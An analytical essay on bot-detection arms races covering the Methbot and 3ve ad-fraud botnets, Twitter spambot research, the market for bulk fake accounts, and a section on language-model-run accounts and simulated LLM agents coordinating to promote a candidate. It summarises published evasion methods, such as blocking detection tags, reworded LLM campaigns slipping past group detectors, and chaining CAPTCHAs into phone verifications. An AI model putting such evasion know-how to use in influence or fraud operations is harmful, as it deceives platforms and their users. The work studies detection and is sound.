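On 20 December 2016 White Ops, a New York firm that sells bot detection, published a report on Methbot listing more than 570,000 of its IP addresses. The firm's chief executive, Michael Tiffany, told AdExchanger that the operation could not recover once advertising companies stopped sending ads to those addresses. He seems to have been right about Methbot itself, since prosecutors date the end of the scheme to that month. Krebs on Security reported at the time that White Ops valued the addresses at about $4 million. The group had leased them, so it lost less than that, but replacing that many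 addresses and forging new records would still have cost far more than a spammer paid to rent another hijacked computer.

Publication of the report also alerted the fraudsters, who deleted more than 26,000 emails from one account named in it and more than 96,000 from another. Police didn't arrest Zhukov until almost two years later.

### 3ve: infected computers and missing measurements

Google and White Ops came across 3ve while they were assessing Methbot's impact. At first it looked like an ordinary, low-volume bot. By its peak it was making at least 3 billion offers of advertising space a day, according to Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), and they had concluded that it was three connected operations:

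| | Where the bots ran | Addresses they appeared to use |
|---|---|---|
| 3ve.1 | Data centres | 200,000–500,000 hijacked from companies, plus fewer than 5,000 infected computers |
| 3ve.2 | Infected computers | About 700,000 belonging to those computers |
| 3ve.3 | Data centres | 15,000–20,000 belonging to other data centres |

Two of the three therefore still ran their bots in data centres. 3ve.3's disguise was even cruder than Methbot's, but data centres had two advantages. They have more bandwidth than home computers, and 3ve.3's operators could quickly find another data centre when somebody blocked theirs.

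3ve.2 used malware called Kovter, which opened a hidden browser on the victim's computer and loaded counterfeit pages with space for video ads. The operators didn't have to forge a registry entry because the IP address belonged to a real household. Prosecutors counted 1.7 million infected computers at one point in time in the part of the scheme they covered. That is more than twice the figure from Google and White Ops, which includes only computers actively producing fraud.

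Detection firms attach a small piece of code, called a tag, to an advertisement to report on the browser showing it. 3ve.2's malware also recognised White Ops' tags and stopped most of them from loading. Blocking a tag lowers recall, just as fooling it into recording a human visitor does. But a blocked tag leaves no record, so somebody can look for blocking by comparing the number of ads sold with the number of tags that reported back.

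Ovsyannikov led the part of 3ve.2 that prosecutors charged. Over about four months, his group's software also checked more than 9.7 million addresses to see whether security firms had already flagged them. He told others not to send traffic from a flagged computer to a platform that relied on the firm that had flagged it, but the computer could still earn money elsewhere. This feedback let the fraudsters avoid a detector without making any bot harder to detect.

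Blocking addresses would have done little lasting damage anyway. A third of 3ve.2's addresses changed every four weeks as new computers were infected, others were cleaned up, and internet providers routinely reassigned addresses. If every address were equally likely to change, a blocklist that covered the whole botnet on its first day would cover two thirds of it after four weeks and about 30 per cent after twelve, even if the fraudsters never noticed the blocklist. It would also increasingly block innocent households that had been assigned the old addresses.

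3ve.1's operators seem to have responded to blocking. In March 2017 they started taking over addresses that belonged to defunct networks. In August they adopted a more complicated arrangement that let them replace blocked addresses faster. By the end of the year they were also impersonating networks still in use, so that anyone who blocked a whole network would cut off legitimate users. Google and White Ops attribute this last step to frustration with blocking. The two companies had no access to the operators' reasoning, but each change made blocking harder, which fits their explanation.

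Google and White Ops let the operators think they had gone unnoticed while the companies mapped the servers, went to the police and protected their own customers. Police arrested Ovsyannikov in Malaysia in October 2018, and the FBI then took over 31 internet domains and searched 89 servers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. 3ve.2's offers of advertising space fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

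That is a clear effect of enforcement, because nothing else is likely to shut down a botnet of that size in a day. The published graph covers only a few days and one operation, so it shows that 3ve.2 stopped but not whether advertisers lost less money to fraud in the following year.

### Did exposing Methbot cause the move?

Prosecutors say Ovsyannikov's botnet scheme began in December 2015, a year before White Ops exposed Methbot. The scheme made more than $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017, or about $56,000 a day, so it was probably already substantial when Methbot closed.

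Ovsyannikov is also the only person charged over both schemes. He had bought from Methbot and advised it while building his own operation. The five who ran Methbot face no charges over the botnet, and there is no public evidence that they moved to home computers after December 2016. CyberScoop's *As Methbot trial gets underway, prosecutors say a former scammer will testify* describes Methbot as laying the groundwork for 3ve. Methbot's techniques may well have done so, but that would have happened even if Methbot had not been exposed.

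Ad fraud had also used infected home computers before Methbot. MarTech's *White Ops reports biggest ad fraud botnet found yet* compares Methbot with two earlier botnets, ZeroAccess and Chameleon, and Digital Guardian's *Methbot* quotes White Ops calling malware on home computers the "more traditional" method. Such botnets were cheap but unreliable, because antivirus companies kept finding and cleaning the computers. Methbot's rented servers avoided that problem. If anything, then, Methbot was a move from home computers to data centres, and enforcement by antivirus companies may have been one reason for it.

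Methbot's exposure could still have sent some business to 3ve. Google and White Ops saw 3ve grow considerably in 2017, and Methbot's customers, including Ovsyannikov's own companies, would have needed a new supplier. But demand was already rising. On 1 December 2016, nineteen days before White Ops published its findings on Methbot, an employee of an advertising network asked Ovsyannikov to increase his traffic. Google and White Ops also learned to recognise more of 3ve, so some of the growth they saw may have been better detection. A jump in the botnet's revenue in January 2017 would suggest that Methbot's business had moved there. The defendants kept spreadsheets, but prosecutors published only the total revenue, not monthly figures.

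### Ads.txt and its limits

Methbot and 3ve both sold space on sites they didn't own. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, introduced a defence called ads.txt. A publisher posts on its website a file that lists every company allowed to sell its advertising space, and buyers can refuse offers from anyone else. More than 500,000 sites had posted such files by November 2018.

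Google and White Ops checked 3ve's offers from early 2018 against these files and found that 80.3 per cent of the offers came from unauthorised sellers. The two companies concluded that the industry could have blocked over 80 per cent of 3ve's ad space if everyone had enforced the lists.

That calculation assumes that the fraudsters would not have changed their behaviour. Almost 20 per cent of the offers already came through authorised sellers, 8.6 per cent from companies selling directly for the publisher and 11 per cent from resellers. Strict enforcement would have given 3ve's operators a good reason to send more of their traffic through such sellers. Ads.txt also checks only who is selling the ad space, so it could not detect the fake visitors when 3ve sometimes sent bots to genuine ad space on real websites.

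A later scheme called 404bot used this gap. Integral Ad Science, another detection firm, described it in February 2020. The scheme's bots reported visits to pages that didn't exist on real publishers' sites. It relied on publishers whose ads.txt files listed many sellers and hadn't been checked carefully, so the fake ad space could pass as authorised. 404bot shows that counterfeiting continued after ads.txt was introduced, but not that ads.txt drove the operators to this method or that counterfeiting was as common as before. A publisher could close much of the gap by removing sellers it didn't recognise, which is much easier than detecting a realistic bot.

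### Five million dollars a day, or seven million in all

White Ops estimated that Methbot was taking $3 million to $5 million a day. In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a loss figure of $7.6 million for the entire scheme. At the rate White Ops estimated, Methbot would have passed that figure in less than three days.

The fraudsters' own accounts show where most of the difference came from. Prosecutors published the entries for one day in October 2016, the month in which White Ops thought Methbot had reached full scale:

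| | White Ops's estimate | Methbot's accounts for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Ad views | 200–400 million | 16 million |
| Revenue per thousand views | About $13 | About $3.50 |
| Total for the day | $2.6–5.2 million | $56,000 |

White Ops's lower estimate is 46 times what Methbot recorded. The number of views accounts for a factor of about 12 and the price per view for a factor of almost 4. Part of the price difference arises because White Ops used what advertisers paid, while Methbot received what was left after the intermediaries' fees. Methbot's figure also covers only one day, which prosecutors may have picked because revenue was high. But even Zhukov, trying to impress a possible business partner in December 2016, offered only 20 to 50 million views a day.

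The same accounts record 442 million offers of advertising space, but fewer than 4 per cent of these led to a view. White Ops' range is much closer to the number of offers than to the number of views. Jason Shaw, who led the fraud laboratory at Integral Ad Science, suggested in the week of the announcement that this was the problem, because most space offered at auction goes unsold, especially the low-quality space that bots produce.

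Others disputed the estimate too. AppNexus found less than $500 of transactions on the listed addresses, and Index Exchange found 14 ad views in its December records, according to AdExchanger. Protected Media's *Was Methbot's Financial Impact Grossly Exaggerated?* (2017) quotes Mike Zaneis, who ran an industry body against fraud, as saying "Not a chance" about the claim that Methbot took millions of dollars a day. These critics had their own interests, since exchanges don't want to admit selling fake views and rival detection firms don't want to admit missing them. AppNexus's low figure may also reflect its 2015 clean-up, which could have sent such traffic to other exchanges.

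White Ops had a commercial reason to publish a large number. Tiffany described its public studies to Digiday as "substantive marketing". HUMAN Security, as White Ops later renamed itself, says it was still repeating the $3 million to $5 million figure at an event in July 2018. But its detection was good. An FBI computer scientist found that almost all the addresses on Zhukov's drive matched White Ops's list. A firm can identify fake traffic correctly and still badly misjudge its cost, which also depends on how much of the ad space sells and at what price. The firm may see little of either.

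The court's figure is also limited, because it came from Google's calculation of what advertisers had paid for traffic from the listed addresses and would leave out any addresses missing from the list. The judge needed only a reasonable estimate, and the sentencing rules applied the same increase to any loss above $3.5 million up to the next threshold, so nobody had much reason to search for more. Zhukov's earnings provide a check on the figure. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, he kept 75 per cent of the proceeds and made more than $4.8 million, which implies total proceeds of about $6.4 million. The true loss may have been somewhat above $7.6 million, but it is very unlikely to have been hundreds of millions.

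The apparent trend depends on which figures are compared. Court records for both schemes suggest that Ovsyannikov's botnet was about four times as large as Methbot. Comparing the botnet's $29 million with White Ops's estimate for Methbot would instead suggest that fraud had collapsed.

### Home connections in 2025

Fraudsters no longer need to infect home computers themselves to make their traffic appear to come from one. Residential proxy services rent out access to other people's internet connections, often without the owners' knowledge. Riley Kilmer, whose company tracks these services, told Krebs on Security (2025) that the company had seen 250 million different residential proxy addresses in 90 days. Advertising fraud is one use, but much of the recent demand seems to come from companies collecting text to train AI models. Fraudsters may therefore have gained easier access to residential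 IP addresses for reasons unrelated to enforcement against them.

Other operations build the fraud into consumer devices. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet that it said had infected more than 10 million cheap television boxes and other devices running uncertified versions of Android. Many of the devices came with the malware already installed.

SlopAds, which HUMAN Security described in September 2025, was a set of 224 Android apps with 38 million downloads. Each app checked how the user had found it and secretly loaded ads only if the user had arrived through one of the operators' advertisements. A reviewer who went straight to the app store would probably have seen nothing wrong, so a test of that kind would have underestimated the problem however many apps the reviewer tried. Google removed the apps.

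Filters still miss some of the easiest cases. Adalytics, a research firm, reported in 2025 that ads for the US Navy and other advertisers had been shown to bots that identified themselves as bots and ran in known data centres. Several of the platforms had said that they filtered bots before bidding. Two detection firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, disputed the findings, according to AdExchanger, and platforms can remove such views from the bill afterwards. The bots were not necessarily fraudulent, and some were probably archiving web pages. But fraudsters have little reason to pay for a better disguise if a filter lets through bots that identify themselves.

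## Twitter spambots: accounts built to pass profile checks

Spammers on Twitter had to fool software that examined profiles, and often the people reading them, whereas the operators of advertising bots had to fool companies that measured browsers. *Social bots* are social media accounts that software runs wholly or in part, and *spambots* are social bots that push scams, products or a politician's messages. Early detectors missed many bots. It is much less clear that detection led operators to build better ones, although researchers usually describe the history of spambots as an arms race in which detectors caught the crude accounts and operators responded with accounts that could pass for people.

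### Judging one account at a time

Cresci's 2020 review, *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, dates the first work on detecting automated accounts in social networks to January 2010. Most early detectors used supervised learning. Researchers labelled a set of accounts as bots or people, and a program learned which features separated the two. Typical features were the number of followers, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, the rate of posting, the share of tweets with links, and how similar the tweets were. These features worked well at first because a spammer tends to follow thousands of strangers, few of whom follow back, and to post the same link repeatedly.

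But a spammer can buy or control nearly all of them. In *Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011) and an extended version, *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (2013), Yang, Harkreader and Gu reported that shops sold followers for between half a cent and five cents each. Spammers could also dilute their links with harmless tweets, such as famous quotations, and use free software to reword one spam tweet into hundreds of versions.

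Yang and colleagues collected nearly 500,000 accounts and identified 2,060 spammers, counting only accounts that posted links to malicious sites. They rebuilt four published detectors, of which the best missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst about 40 per cent. The missed spammers had more followers and more tweets than spammers in general, which Yang and colleagues took as confirmation that spammers had evolved to evade detection.

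A detector that relies on follower counts will miss spammers with ordinary follower counts, however they got them, so their presence among the missed accounts doesn't show that spammers were reacting to detectors. The shops that sell followers are better evidence of deliberate faking, although some of their customers presumably just wanted to look popular.

### What it costs to fake a feature

The more lasting contribution was a way to rate features by the cost of evading them. Yang and colleagues defined the robustness of a feature $F$ as

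$$R(F) = C(F) - P(F)$$

where $C(F)$ is what a spammer pays to get past the feature and $P(F)$ is the profit from the spamming this makes possible. Take a detector that flags anyone who follows more than $T$ accounts for each follower. A spammer who wants to follow $N$ accounts needs $N/T$ followers. If a follower costs $c$ and each account followed brings in $p$, the robustness of this feature is

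$$R = \frac{N}{T}c - Np$$

With $N$ = 2,000 and $T$ = 1, the spammer has to buy 2,000 followers, which cost about $10 at the cheapest shop and $98 at the most expensive. Evasion is profitable whenever $p$ is greater than $c/T$, whatever the value of $N$, so each account followed has to bring in only about half a cent to five cents, depending on the shop.

Of the 25 features they listed, Yang and colleagues rated 15 as low in robustness, six as medium and four as high. Two of the four rated high measure an account's position in the network of who follows whom. People tend to follow friends and colleagues who also know each other, but a spammer follows strangers and cannot make them follow one another. The third compares the number of accounts a user follows with the median follower count of those accounts. A spammer could raise the average by following a few celebrities, but to raise the median,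 about half the accounts it follows would have to be popular, which leaves fewer likely victims. The fourth is the age of the account. Spammers can't change a creation date, but they can register accounts and leave them idle, so this feature may be weaker than its rating.

A detector with ten new features and eight older ones caught 85 per cent of the spammers and flagged fewer innocent accounts than the four earlier detectors, which caught 61 to 78 per cent. With only the eight older features, it caught 74 per cent. In a new random sample of 3,500 accounts, it flagged 70, of which 37 posted spam, 25 were suspicious advertisers and eight were neither. Yang and colleagues count the advertisers as correct flags, which gives a precision of 89 per cent. But their own definition of spammers excluded advertisers who didn't post malicious content, and if the 25 are counted as errors, precision is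 53 per cent.

The features that were hardest to fake were not the most useful. On three tests of how well each of 18 features separated spammers from other users, the median-follower measure, which is hard to fake, ranked 16th or 17th. The share of tweets with links, which is easy to fake, ranked between second and fourth. Most spammers had apparently not bothered to fake it. A developer who picks features by how well they work now will therefore tend to pick some that spammers can easily defeat later.

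Yang and colleagues based the ratings on reasoning about costs and did not have spammers, or anyone playing them, try to evade the new detector. They also acknowledge that nobody had good figures for spammers' profits, which the formula needs.

### The 2017 benchmark

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, described three groups of accounts that they considered a new generation of spambots. The first group was nearly 1,000 accounts that a marketing firm ran for a candidate for mayor of Rome. These accounts had thousands of followers, stolen photographs and invented biographies, and they posted a few quotations, songs and videos a day. They all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. Dozens of people tried to start conversations with them. The second group, of 3,457 accounts, promoted a mobile app called Talnts, and the third,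 of 464, mixed advertisements for Amazon products with harmless tweets.

Cresci and colleagues left these accounts alone for years, along with some older types of bot, and then checked which ones Twitter had suspended:

| Group | Average year of creation | Still active | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2011 | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| New: Rome retweeters | 2012 | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| New: Talnts promoters | 2014 | 96.1% | 3.8% |
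| New: Amazon advertisers | 2011 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Older type: Yang and colleagues' spammers | 2009 | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Older type: scam links | 2014 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Bought fake followers | 2012 | 25.4% | 73.5% |

The new bots survived almost as well as human accounts, but so did most of the spammers that Yang and colleagues had identified years earlier. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* reports that platforms removed 5 per cent of newer bots and 60 per cent of older ones in this experiment. The 60 per cent figure fits the data only if it includes the fake followers, which made up three quarters of the accounts in the older groups, and it falls to 17 per cent without them.

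Cresci and colleagues also paid 247 people to judge accounts as bots or genuine users, with at least three people judging each account. The judges recognised 91 per cent of the traditional spambots but only 24 per cent of the new ones. The 91 per cent figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only judges who did well on test questions, and all the bots in those questions were traditional ones.

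The average was 24 per cent, but the judges caught 51 per cent of the Amazon advertisers and only 8 per cent of the Rome retweeters. They also mistook 8 per cent of real people for bots, so they did no better than chance on the Rome accounts.

Published detectors had similar trouble. The table gives the recall of each method on two of the new groups:

| Method | Rome retweeters | Amazon advertisers |
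|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot, a public service using over 1,000 features | 21% | 95% |
| Yang and colleagues' detector | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering based mainly on the text of tweets | 36% | 31% |
| Clustering based on links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% |
| "Digital DNA", comparing sequences of actions | 97% | 86% |

Yang and colleagues' detector had caught 85 per cent of the spammers in its own dataset. BotOrNot judged accounts one at a time, yet it found nearly all the Amazon advertisers. Some of the new groups were evidently easier to detect than others, and the claim that such bots are indistinguishable from people depends heavily on the Rome accounts.

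### Looking for accounts that act alike

The two successful methods compared accounts with each other. Digital DNA, which Cresci and colleagues had developed, writes each account's history as a string of letters, for example one for a tweet, another for a reply and a third for a retweet. It then looks for long sequences that many accounts share. People's histories rarely match for long, but a program that runs a thousand accounts tends to repeat itself. The method needs no labelled examples, so it can in principle find new kinds of bot. Other researchers were also turning to group detection. Among 236 detectors that *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* classifies, new group detectors outnumbered new single-account ones for the first time in 2018.

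An operator gives up more by hiding coordination than by improving profiles, because coordination is usually what the client is paying for. If 1,000 accounts retweet everything a candidate posts, their identical retweets are easy to spot. If each account instead retweets a random tenth of the posts, any two accounts will share only about one post in a hundred. But each post then gets about 100 retweets instead of 1,000, and to make up the difference the operator needs 10,000 accounts, each with its own photograph, biography and followers. Spreading the retweets over several days would also help to hide the coordination, but a candidate wants attention while the post is new. Improving an account's biography doesn't reduce or delay its retweets, and may make the account more persuasive.

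There are reasons to discount the high scores, though. Cresci and colleagues labelled the new bots by looking for accounts that behaved alike, so the labels favour detectors that do the same. Of the accounts that had retweeted the Rome candidate, they certified only half as bots, so a detector would not have been penalised for missing any bots among the rest that behaved less uniformly. One of the two successful methods also failed at first, putting bots and people into a single cluster, until Cresci and colleagues replaced its clustering step.

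The operators also had little reason to hide from group detectors, because few existed at the time. The results show that these methods could find operators who weren't trying to hide their coordination. Single-account detectors had also done well before spammers had much reason to evade them.

### Did the bots evolve?

Crude and well-disguised bots existed side by side, and the dates in the 2017 benchmark don't fit a simple succession from one to the other. The "new" Amazon advertisers were created in 2011 on average, three years before the "traditional" accounts that posted scam links. Creation dates are an imperfect guide, though, since an operator may keep accounts in reserve.

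The groups also did different things. The scam accounts tried to cheat people, while the Talnts accounts promoted an app and the Rome accounts retweeted a politician. Twitter may have been less interested in suspending the Talnts and Rome accounts, even where it could detect them. The survival figures therefore don't show whether accounts lasted because they were hard to detect or because enforcement was weak.

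New bots were also found because somebody looked for them. The Rome accounts drew attention by retweeting one candidate during an election, and similar accounts may have existed for years without anyone noticing. By 2017 political campaigns had become more interested in social media, so some operators were probably new and had never run a crude spambot. Nobody tracked the same operators before and after a detector came into use, whereas prosecutors could do this to some extent with Methbot. Some operators probably did adapt, but these data cannot distinguish substitution from selection, new arrivals or discovery.

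The remaining evidence is that older detectors failed on newer bots, but there is good reason to doubt that the bots' evolution explains this. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found that a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", could separate bots from people in the 2017 benchmark with 98 per cent accuracy.

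The reason was that the human accounts came from an earlier project, which had contacted people who tweeted about natural disasters and asked them for more information. Cresci and colleagues had described them as a random sample of genuine users. A complicated detector trained on this benchmark could get a near-perfect score by learning the same quirk of how the accounts were collected, and nobody would notice from the score. The people who built another dataset, from 2020, had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. On that dataset, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82 per cent accuracy, five points below the best published result.

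Hays and colleagues then trained a detector on all but one of ten datasets and tested it on the one left out. For seven of the ten, its average accuracy across bots and people was between 52 and 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It did better on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the rest. Detectors trained on Yang and colleagues' data in particular did badly elsewhere. A fall from 85 per cent recall to 17 per cent is therefore about what one would expect from moving a detector to any new dataset, even if bots had not changed at all. (This test used only four basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so richer detectors might transfer better.)

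Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, replied that Hays and colleagues had tested only supervised detectors, which were already well known to transfer poorly, and had ignored group detection. They also argued that simple rules work because all the bots in a botnet have the same operator and goal, so each botnet has its own quirks. They considered an unbiased sample of bots impossible because nobody knows how many botnets remain undiscovered or what they look like.

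Both points are fair, but the second supports the doubt about evolution. If every botnet has its own quirks, a detector trained on one will miss the next, whether or not the next operator was trying to evade it. Botnet quirks also don't explain the earthquake problem, which came from the sample of people.

### Bots that made no effort to hide

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer (formerly BotOrNot) on easy cases. They collected its scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months. The human accounts included those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and more than half of the bots came from lists of openly labelled ones. Botometer scores each account from 0 to 1, and they used a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study.

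Rauchfleisch and Kaiser weighted the sample so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots, an estimate for Twitter as a whole that other researchers dispute. Precision was then 59 per cent and recall 20 per cent. When the human accounts all belonged to German politicians, precision fell to 24 per cent. They checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found possible automation in only one, who had linked a Facebook account to Twitter. Most of the others had not been tweeting. Scores also changed over time, and 27 per cent of one group of bots scored both above and below the threshold during the three months.

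A later version of Botometer performed better. But this version missed four fifths of the bots in a test where many didn't pretend to be human, so a failure to flag a disguised bot is little evidence of a good disguise. False positives also matter for the history, because if a researcher applies such a tool to a political debate and finds many accounts that look remarkably human, those accounts may belong to real people.

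Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) argue in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that studies based on Botometer investigated only false positives and artefacts, and that no one has shown a credible example of a malicious social bot. The Rome retweeters look like a counterexample, at least on a broad definition of such a bot. Cresci and colleagues identified them by comparing their behaviour, without relying on Botometer.

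### Accounts run by language models

Language models can now write an account's biography and posts, which makes the 10,000 varied accounts in the example above much cheaper to run, though the operator still has to register or buy them. Researchers have observed networks of accounts posting machine-written text on real platforms.

Some detectors still judge these accounts one at a time. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs programs that estimate whether a machine wrote each tweet, summarises the results across the account's whole posting history, and combines them with other signals. A whole history provides more evidence than a single short tweet. But many people also use language models to write or translate posts, so signs of machine writing are becoming weaker evidence of a bot.

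Groups of accounts run by language models may still be detectable from how they coordinate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 such accounts, ten of which were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. When these ten learned who their teammates were, they interacted more with each other, wrote more similar posts and shared more of the same content, although nobody had told them how to coordinate. The effect was nearly as strong as when they held regular meetings to vote on strategy. Because nobody had asked them to avoid detection, the experiment shows only what such agents do by default, not what a careful operator could make them do.

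Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested that harder case on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast posts to subscribers. They took 1.07 million real messages from 195 channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, and inserted campaigns written by a language model. Because they had planted the campaigns, they knew exactly what a detector missed, unlike researchers working with Twitter's suspensions.

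Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out or dropped the links. Comparing the meaning of messages worked better and found loud campaigns, even in several languages, but it missed quiet ones. An operator can therefore still escape group detection by keeping a campaign quiet, though it would presumably reach fewer people, the same sacrifice the Rome operator would have faced.

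The method that compared meanings also depended on how varied the ordinary messages were. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram where a language model had written everything, and every detector failed. The simulated messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. Real platforms are far less uniform, but group detection could get harder as ordinary users use language models to write more of their posts.

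*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that coordinated patterns can arise without any intent to manipulate. Supporters of a cause often share the same posts within minutes of each other, particularly during a war or an election. On the real Telegram data, false positives from comparing meanings fell unevenly across political perspectives, so a platform that acted on every flag would have silenced some sides more than others.

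## The market for fake accounts: prices and supply after mass suspensions

Each spambot needs its own account, and many operators buy accounts from merchants who register them in bulk. These merchants advertise openly, so researchers can track their prices and place orders.

A merchant can't keep selling accounts for less than they cost to make. That cost includes meeting the platform's registration requirements, such as an email address, a phone number or a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for software), and replacing any accounts the platform suspends before they are sold. An effective new check should therefore raise the price, but if merchants have found a cheap way around it, the price should stay the same or fall, even if the platform is catching many fakes. Prices can be observed without detecting any fake accounts, so they avoid the main problem with catch counts. The extra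 price of an account that passes a stricter check is also a rough estimate of $k$, the switching cost in the earlier model, and of the evasion cost used in Yang and colleagues' robustness formula.

### Buying 121,027 Twitter accounts

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Individual merchants rarely changed their prices, and they filled 70 per cent of orders within a day. Krebs on Security put the total cost at just over $5,000.

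Twitter's checks at registration had some effect on the price. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, 56 per cent more than the $30 for those without. Merchants sold email addresses for $5 or $6 per thousand, which accounts for about a third of the gap. The rest may be for the work of answering the confirmation message, or the merchants who confirmed addresses may have charged more anyway.

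Twitter mostly suspended accounts for what they did, such as posting spam links, so merchants could stockpile accounts before selling them. The purchased accounts had a median age of 31 days at sale, and one merchant's were almost a year old. Twitter's existing defences caught only 8 per cent of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant.

Thomas and colleagues therefore built a classifier that looked at how an account was registered. It first grouped each merchant's accounts by the format of their names and email addresses. One merchant, for example, sold accounts with a display name like "Wendy Hunt", the username "WendyHunt5" and a Hotmail address made of random letters and four digits. Each group of at least ten accounts became a pattern. The classifier then checked three signs of automation: whether the new user had taken the usual signup steps, such as importing contacts; which browser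 was reported; and how long it took to submit the form, which one merchant's program did in a second at most.

The patterns matched 95 per cent of the purchased accounts, but this somewhat overstates recall because the patterns were derived from those same accounts. Several merchants changed their registration methods at about the same times, in October and January, perhaps because they used the same software and its maker had updated it. Thomas and colleagues did not expect the classifier to stay accurate once merchants could react to it, and used it only on past registrations, which merchants could no longer alter.

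### The mass suspension and the two weeks after it

Twitter ran the classifier on every account registered since March 2012 and suspended several million, including many that merchants had already sold. It started with batches of ten thousand to see how many owners would complain. The owners of only 0.08 per cent of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93 per cent of those requests to be fraudulent. From this Thomas and colleagues calculated a precision of 99.99 per cent. That figure could be too high, because people who had lost interest in their accounts may not have appealed, but a manual check of a sample gave nearly the same result.

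Thomas and colleagues then ordered another 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks, and 90 per cent were already suspended when they arrived. One merchant, asked for replacements, replied that all its stock was gone and that every seller had the same problem. Two weeks later, they bought 6,879 more accounts, of which 54 per cent were suspended on arrival. Many of the suspended accounts were probably old stock, since Twitter had not yet built the classifier into its registration process.

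Merchants did not noticeably raise their prices at any point. Somebody who followed only the advertised price would have concluded that the suspension had achieved nothing, but a buyer cares about the price of an account that works. If an account costs $p$ and a share $d$ arrives dead, each working account costs

$$\frac{p}{1-d}$$

At 4 cents an account, each working account effectively cost 40 cents immediately after the suspension and about 9 cents two weeks later, unless the merchant replaced dead accounts for free. Many merchants offered 48 hours of support, but a merchant with no working stock couldn't supply replacements.

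The effect was therefore large but apparently short-lived. Two weeks is too soon to tell where the market settled, and Thomas and colleagues don't report whether Twitter's users saw less spam. In ordinary months these merchants had registered only 10 to 20 per cent of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, so most spam accounts came from other sources.

### Destroying stock and raising costs

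The suspension destroyed the merchants' accounts, but they recovered quickly because they still had what they needed to make more: their software, a supply of email addresses and, for the larger merchants, thousands of internet addresses to register from.

Suppose a merchant spends 2 cents making each account, sells 50,000 a month at 4 cents each, and keeps 100,000 in stock. If the platform suspends the entire stock, the merchant loses the $2,000 it cost to make, plus some sales while restocking. The $2,000 comes to a third of a cent for each of the 600,000 accounts sold over the next year. New accounts still cost 2 cents each to make, and if other merchants are competing for the same buyers, the price will probably go back to about 4 cents.

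Suppose instead that the platform leaves the stock alone but introduces a check that adds 10 cents to the cost of every new account. For two months nothing happens, because the merchant is selling old stock. After that, the merchant can't sell for less than 12 cents without losing money. A spammer who earns 50 cents from an account will still buy at that price, but one who earns 8 cents has no reason to, even though he would have come back after the mass suspension.

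A platform could try to get the same result by repeatedly suspending the accounts merchants have in stock, but merchants can respond by stocking fewer. Some of the merchants that Thomas and colleagues bought from already made accounts to order and delivered them less than a day old. Repeated suspensions work better against accounts in use. If an account survives for half as long, a spammer has to buy twice as many, which has the same effect as permanently doubling the price.

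### Google's phone check and the way round it

A phone number costs more than an email address, and a platform can limit how many accounts each number may verify. In the Twitter study, merchants asked 10 cents for an ordinary Facebook account and between 45 cents and $1.50 for a phone-verified one.

Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, studied the same kind of market for Google accounts. They first bought 2,217 phone-verified accounts from seven merchants, at $85 to $500 per thousand. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68 per cent within a month.

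Thomas and colleagues found that the price of these accounts fell by 30 to 40 per cent over the months they tracked. They traced the fall to internet phone numbers, which work without a SIM card. A free texting service gave a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. With that number, a merchant could get five more from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service. Each of those could verify five Google accounts, so solving one CAPTCHA was enough for 25 accounts.

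Paid CAPTCHA solvers charged about 70 cents per thousand solutions, so the 40 needed for 1,000 accounts would have cost around 3 cents. SIM cards sold for $140 to $420 per thousand, so the 200 needed at five accounts per card would have cost $28 to $84. Every account still passed the phone check, but passing it no longer cost merchants anything. Between October and January, this method accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

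In January, Google blocked the phone numbers that anyone could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It limited other known internet phone numbers to one account each, and did the same for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian mobile carriers. The price of accounts rose back to its earlier level.

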